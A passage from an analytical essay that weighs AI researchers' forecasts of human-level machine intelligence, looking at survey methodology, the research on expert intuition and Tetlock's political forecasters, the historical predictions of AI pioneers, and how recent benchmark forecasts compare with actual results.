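Answers about the next few decades can't show it either. Imagine two researchers, Anna and Ben. Anna is certain that HLMI will arrive eventually but thinks it could take a long time. Ben thinks there is a 40% chance that it never will, but expects it sooner than Anna does if it comes at all. Their probabilities that it will have arrived after *t* years are:

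Anna: 1 − e<sup>−0.01*t*</sup>

Ben: 0.6 × (1 − e<sup>−0.0213*t*</sup>)

| Years from now | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 18.1% | 20.8% |
| 50 | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 52.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 60.0% |

The FAOL question covers 10, 20 and 50 years. Anna and Ben would probably both round their answers to 10%, 20% and 40%. The team would then fit the same curve to both, ending at 100%, so Ben's 40% chance of "never" would disappear. The HLMI question uses 40 years instead of 50, an old mistake the team has kept for consistency, but Anna and Ben would differ by less than two percentage points there too.

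Adamczewski criticises the gamma curves for another reason. A gamma curve can pass through any two of a person's answers but usually not all three. When the fit is bad, the curve tends to match two of them closely and miss the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent thought there was a 90% chance of the event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This turned a one in ten chance that the event would take longer, or never happen, into one in 5,000.

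He tried curves that pass through all three answers, and the combined forecast hardly changed, so the choice of curve has little effect on the headline date. But his replacements are also probability distributions over dates, which by definition add up to 100%, so they also leave out any chance that computers never match human intelligence.

The problem is easiest to see in the FAOL forecast. With the original method, it reaches 50% in 2116 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Hardly anybody has a considered opinion about the 29th century. The slow rise probably comes from both people who expect full automation to take a very long time and people who think it will never happen, and the combined curve doesn't separate the two groups.

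### What researchers have in common

AI researchers learn from similar textbooks, read many of the same papers and follow the same news. So even if every one of them replied to a survey, their answers might amount to only a handful of independent opinions.

The news probably affects the experts' answers, since the forecast date for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier in the period when ChatGPT appeared. This isn't copying, because independent judges would also change their minds after seeing a striking new product. But if ChatGPT gave them a wrong idea of how close human-level machines were, many of them made the same mistake, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it.

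Forecasts also differed by region. In 2016, respondents from Asia put the 50% date for HLMI 30 years away, while North Americans put it 74 years away. By 2023 the gap was smaller, but respondents with a first degree from Asia still expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else.

Researchers in Beijing and Boston can read the same papers, so technical knowledge probably doesn't explain a 44-year difference in forecasts. Attitudes to technology or local news coverage may explain it. If knowledge shaped the forecasts, experience and citations should predict them better than geography does, but the surveys found no clear effect of experience or citations.

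However, the regional gap also shows that researchers don't all follow one official opinion about when HLMI will arrive. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this, and 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

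Researchers disagree much less about whether machines will ever match people. That could be because the evidence is better, or because they share an assumption they have never questioned. Dietterich complained to Scientific American that ESPAI's team doesn't ask respondents to justify their forecasts. Without those justifications, we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

### How much of this reaches "ever"

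Adamczewski's averages let us estimate how many people wrote "never" in 2023. Of the people who answered about HLMI, 875 were in the group that supplied the years. Since the team recorded "never" as 100 million years, each such answer would add about 114,000 years to that group's average.

The respondents' average answer for a 50% chance was 1,310 years, which is so low that nobody can have answered "never". Their average for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years, which is what four "never" answers would produce. At least 85% of the group gave a date within the next century for a 90% chance. On the FAOL question, no more than about 1% can have answered "never", even for a 90% chance.

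These shares are much lower than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where 4.1% ticked "never" for a 50% chance and 16.5% for a 90% chance. The format probably explains part of the difference. Müller and Bostrom offered a box marked "never", while ESPAI respondents had to think of typing the word in a space for a number. Some doubters may have left the space blank, and the team excluded incomplete answers. But only about 3% of the answers to all the timing questions were incomplete. If the HLMI question was typical, counting every incomplete answer as "never" would still leave the "never" shares at only a few percent.

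The other group, which supplied probabilities, provides a separate check. At least 85% of them gave HLMI a 10% or greater chance of arriving within 40 years, so at most about 15% could have been strong disbelievers, who think it has less than a 10% chance of ever arriving. The true share was probably far smaller.

The effects of wording and format therefore cast much more doubt on the dates than on the agreement about "ever". A researcher may answer 2047 or 2116 depending on how someone asks, but she expects the machine to exist in both cases. The fitted curves do make the agreement about "ever" harder to judge, because they hide people like Ben, but this affects only readers who rely on the combined forecast. The original answers from the group that supplied years don't have this problem.

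Response bias could affect both questions. A person who thinks HLMI is impossible may see little point in answering a survey about the future of AI. But response bias could turn an evenly divided field into a large majority only if it were several times stronger than any difference that Grace and colleagues found.

Two faults matter most for the question of whether HLMI will ever arrive. People who believe it will may be more likely to enter the field, and people in the field may share assumptions they have never examined. Either could produce near-agreement even if every invited researcher replied to a perfectly worded survey. To find out how serious these faults are, pollsters would have to put the same questions to people with similar training who went into other work, and ask AI researchers why they expect HLMI and whether they have ever seriously considered that it might be impossible.

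## Whether anyone can be expert on so distant a question

Even a perfectly run survey would be worth little if nobody can judge what machines will do decades or centuries from now. Sceptics of expert forecasts say people learn to judge well only when events follow regular patterns and they soon find out whether they were right. The arrival of a machine that matches human intelligence would be a one-time event, and many of the people now predicting it may not live to see whether it happens.

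### Where experts judge well

This principle draws heavily on work by two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with good intuitions, such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agree that skilled intuition requires a situation with reliable cues and enough chance to learn them.

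A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit may notice that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it, because she has seen the early signs in many other babies. A stock trader is unlikely to develop a similar skill at predicting share prices, because any public information that could predict a price would already have changed it.

A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists, because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. Kahneman was particularly interested in people who use their knowledge successfully for one purpose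 and then apply it to another. An analyst may get plenty of feedback on her short-term judgements, but the feedback on her long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

AI researchers seem to be in this position. A researcher who predicts that a change in training will improve a model may find out within days whether she was right, and over a career she can learn to make such predictions well. When she answers a survey question about 2060, she has to rely on the same knowledge, though she has never had feedback on such a question. She may feel just as sure of her answer, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

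Their paper is about intuition, though, and some distant forecasts don't depend on it. Astronomers can calculate Goldman's eclipse of 2130 from laws tested on many earlier eclipses. Nobody has a comparably tested theory of what human-level intelligence requires. The argument that the brain is a physical system, so a machine could do what it does, is at least reasoning rather than intuition, and an outsider can examine its premises. The principle weakens survey answers more, since most respondents had thought little about the subject and probably answered largely from intuition.

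### Tetlock's political forecasters

The best-known test of long-range expert forecasting is reported in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 professional advisers and commentators on politics and economics to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. He collected more than 80,000 estimates and compared them with what happened. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

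Kahneman and Klein attribute experts' failures at long-range forecasting to the task itself. They ask readers to imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The 20th century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

Technology seems less sensitive to accidents of that kind. Computer chips improved steadily for decades through the work of many engineers, few of whom were indispensable. Tetlock's experts also weren't judging what was physically possible, which is much of what people ask AI researchers and neuroscientists. His result is therefore weak evidence about how well these two groups can judge what a computer could do.

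Tetlock's findings are much better evidence about AI experts' judgement of politics. His experts had at least studied politics, and they still failed at questions like whether governments will allow AI research in 2080 or whether a war will have stopped it by then.

### What the founders of AI predicted

People who argue that AI researchers can't predict AI's progress usually cite the field's early history. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many famous forecasts to their original sources and found that some deserve their bad reputation more than others.

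In a 1957 talk, which he published with Allen Newell in 1958, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a list of such forecasts.

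Simon also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than in other work. Simon's remark about comparative advantage therefore doesn't limit his prediction about what machines would be able to do, and that prediction was wrong.

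Marvin Minsky, who had helped propose the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". His most extreme reported forecast, which he may not have made, appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970, which quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He vehemently denied saying it, and the article is unreliable in other ways, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

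Other pioneers were more careful. John McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good estimated separately whether and when someone would build a really useful artificial brain. He thought it more likely than not to happen within 100 years. If it did, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. He later named 1978, then about 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates were too early, but the 100 years he first allowed don't end until 2059.

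These quotations are public statements by a few prominent people. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, suggests that such statements tend to be more optimistic than the opinions of researchers in general, citing Donald Michie's 1972 poll. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists the poll's answers as numbers of people, which supports the guess that the published figures weren't percentages.

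The 17 people who expected adult human-level AI within 20 years were too optimistic. The 20 who chose 50 years, which meant 2022, were also too early, but only by a few years if Chen and colleagues are right that language models now have human-level intelligence. The 26 who chose more than 50 years have not yet been proved wrong. So the field as a whole was less overconfident than its most quotable members, though more than a quarter of those polled expected success within 20 years.

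### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a larger collection of forecasts. Two researchers had searched the literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, including 95 about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date. Many of the dates were more than 50 years apart, so most had to be badly wrong.

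The forecasts also tended to put AI a similar number of years ahead, regardless of when people made them. Of 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

Twenty years is a convenient answer because it is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that she may have retired before anyone can say she was wrong. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes a version of the pattern called Platt's Law, according to which AI is always about 30 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected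 death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, a 2016 post by AI Impacts, traces the error to a misread column in the spreadsheet, which seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error, so their data don't show that AI experts predict no better than anyone else.

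Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they did:

| Group | Said 10 to 25 years | Said more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but futurists and people trying to build AGI favored 10 to 25 years most strongly. Other AI researchers were nearly as likely to say more than 75 years as 10 to 25.

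It can be reasonable to keep forecasting that something is the same number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", meaning hard work, and "insight", meaning an unexpected new idea. Companies can usually estimate roughly when they will finish a video game, which is mostly grind. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem, because that takes insight. If human-level AI needed one insight, and researchers had a 3.4% chance of finding it each year, the correct median forecast would stay at 20 years until they found it.

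The recent surveys don't follow the pattern. The ESPAI date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Researchers who were only repeating a comfortable number of years would not have shortened it by so much.

### Recent forecasts against results

Forecasters have made many predictions since 2016 that can now be checked. They have generally underestimated what AI would do, though not on every question.

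In 2023 Alexander checked the 2016 ESPAI forecasts for 32 narrower achievements. Where he could judge the median forecast, it was too early six times and too late six. The experts had correctly forecast 2023 as the year AI would write a high school history essay.

The 2022 forecasts looked much worse. Nine achievements had come earlier than the median forecast. None had come later, but none could have by 2023, because the earliest date the 2022 respondents had given for anything was 2024. However, eight of the nine also came before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of happening. If those probabilities had been accurate, only about three of the 32 achievements would have come that early.

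ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey, accounted for five of the nine errors. Respondents had expected those five tasks to take AI between four and ten years. These errors largely reflect a single surprise, but some of the others are harder to excuse. A program had already beaten top human players at poker in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents predicted that AI would not play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

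Alexander thinks people may give a similar number of years whenever they are asked. In 2022, the typical forecast date was three years later than it had been in 2016. It would have stayed the same if respondents had predicted fixed dates, and moved six years later if they had repeated the same number of years. The good results from 2016 could therefore be partly luck, if the achievements happened to come after about the number of years that people tend to give.

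The Forecasting Research Institute has also found experts underestimating AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it reports that LEAP's median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress, though the test's problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

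An earlier tournament included both specialists and superforecasters. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in 2022, and 38 of their questions, on AI and other subjects, had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated it the most. The specialists' knowledge of AI may therefore have helped them a little, but it didn't make them accurate.

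In spring 2026 LEAP's panelists forecast a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time instead of half the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours 6 minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, more than four-fifths of the expected increase had happened in less than three weeks. The forecast could still be right only if progress nearly stops for the rest of the year.

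A group of enthusiasts did better. In a survey for 2025, 421 people, most of whom had heard about it through the newsletter or social media posts of a group called AI Digest, forecast test results and some effects of AI on the world. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's review of their forecasts gives these medians and results:

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
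| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
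| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

They were close on three of the five tests and too low on the other two. They underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half but overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

Accurate short-term forecasts can show that people understand the tests without showing that they are right about HLMI. Eli Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that people who expected HLMI sooner tended to forecast higher test scores, but two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much the tests have to do with human-level intelligence.

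Forecasters show some skill at short-term AI questions. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, including 56 about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before, though by less on AI than on all questions together. Metaculus forecasters soon learn whether they were right, so they get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein say people need, but nobody gets that feedback on a forecast about the next century.

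### Flight, atomic energy and fusion

People who trust the majority like to quote experts who wrongly called something impossible. In the early 1900s the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical machine for flying people long distances. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later, physicists in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor.

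People who distrust the majority prefer the example of fusion power. Alexander repeats the joke that fusion is 30 years in the future "and always will be". Physicists have been trying to generate electricity from fusion since the 1950s, but no fusion plant yet supplies any to the public.

All three resemble AI in that nature had already shown they were physically possible. Birds flew, radioactive atoms released energy, and the sun ran on fusion, just as brains are intelligent. That was a good reason to doubt anyone who said people couldn't do the same, but engineers still didn't know how to do it or how long it would take. Fusion power may still work, so its history gives much more reason to doubt predicted dates than to doubt that a technology will ever work.

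Examples of experts wrongly saying "never" prove little because people choose them after they know the result. Events can settle a prediction of "never" only by proving it wrong, so if experts said it about 100 inventions and were right about 95, a list of settled predictions would contain only the five mistakes. A few correct predictions rest on established laws of physics, such as the claim that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, but people don't collect them because they aren't surprising.

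Hindsight makes the chosen cases look clearer than they were. *AI prediction case study 1*, a discussion of the Dartmouth workshop, points out that people often believe past events couldn't have turned out differently and that everyone at the time should have known what would happen. Rutherford knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, but reactors depended on a chain reaction, and nobody had yet shown how to produce one.

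To learn from history, an outsider would need a full list of what experts said about proposed inventions, including forgotten predictions. The blog Cold Takes reports that broad searches for past futurists' track record mostly showed how hard that record is to judge.

### Whether "ever" is easier than "when"

Someone who accepts all this can still defend the majority by arguing that, to predict that machines will eventually match people, an expert needs to know only that it is possible and that people will keep trying. Predicting a date also requires knowing how many obstacles remain, how quickly people will overcome them and how much money they will have.

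Simon's chess forecast is a small example. He was wrong about the date by 30 years but right that a computer would become the world's best player. Good may turn out to be right about his 100 years after being wrong about every date he named. One can't conclude much from two cases, for the same reason that one can't from Newcomb and Rutherford, but they show that forecasters who get dates wrong can still be right about whether something will happen.

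Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing how robust a prediction is by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the prediction would still have come true. When Armstrong tried this on Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, it seemed to depend mainly on there being a market economy and no major catastrophe. A forecast of HLMI in 2042 easily fails the test, because the date would be different if one company had gone bankrupt or one important idea had come ten years later. The prediction that someone will build it eventually would still hold after most changes of that size. It would also hold if the sex of most world leaders were different, unless one of them started a war that permanently ended research.

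So "ever" is easier, but the defence is incomplete, because a thing can be possible, and people can keep trying, without anyone finding out how to do it. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof that learning is intractable fails, but it was aimed at this gap. An expert who says "eventually" must also believe that people can find a way.

The parts of the prediction call for different kinds of knowledge. Experts' agreement deserves the most weight on whether a machine could do what people do, because that question is about brains and computers as they are now, and experts get some feedback on it. A neuroscientist who models a circuit can see whether the model behaves like the real one, and an AI researcher who thinks training can't produce some ability may see a system acquire it a year later. Still, experts have never been able to check the whole claim at once.

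Whether people can work out how to build the machine is harder to judge. Past progress is some evidence that they can, but if the last step needs an insight, researchers may not know what is missing. Whether people will keep trying is a political question, and Tetlock's experts did no better than newspaper readers at forecasting those. This forecast is probably an easy one, because the work could continue in any of several countries and the rewards for success would be enormous. But an AI researcher who is 99% sure that the machine is possible, and thinks there is a 10% chance that people will stop for good before they build it, should be no more than about 89% sure that it will ever exist. An outsider has little reason to prefer the researcher's 10% to her own estimate.

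### Why "eventually" can't build a record

A prediction without a deadline can come true, but it can't fail just because time passes. If no machine has matched human intelligence by 2100, or by 2500, someone who said "eventually" can still say it will take longer.

A prediction that something will "eventually" be invented can never be proved wrong, so experts can't be judged by their record on such predictions. Suppose a researcher predicts that 100 inventions will eventually exist, and 30 of them do by the time she dies. She has 30 successes, 70 undecided cases and no failures. Someone who said "eventually" about everything would have at least as many successes and no failures either, so we can't tell from the researcher's record whether her judgement is good.

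Waiting can still count as evidence, provided that the forecaster says when she expects the machine. Imagine two people who are both 90% sure that it will arrive eventually. The first thinks that if it comes at all, it is equally likely to come in any of the next 100 years, and the second spreads the same 90% evenly over the next 1,000. Here is how sure each should be if the machine hasn't arrived and they have learned nothing else:

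| Years without the machine | Expected it within 100 years | Expected it within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 82% | 90% |
| 90 | 47% | 89% |
| 100 | 0% | 89% |

After a century the first person would have to admit she was wrong, while the second would hardly have changed her mind. A survey asking only whether the machine will ever exist would have recorded the same answer from both. LEAP's question about AGI before 2100 is better because it has a deadline, but the deadline is too far away to help anyone decide whom to trust now.

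A valid impossibility proof could refute the majority's view that computers will eventually match human intelligence. So could the discovery that the brain depends on a process that no computer can imitate even approximately. The view is therefore open to evidence, even though the passing of time alone can't disprove it.

Researchers could also build a partial track record by betting on nearer-term results on which the two sides disagree. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI sooner forecast higher test scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail constantly renewed tests comes closer to a fair trial. If machines keep passing such tests, that should count against Landgrebe and Smith's theory and in favour of people who expected the machines to pass. But someone who is right about the next ten years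 of tests could still be wrong about the last obstacle to HLMI.
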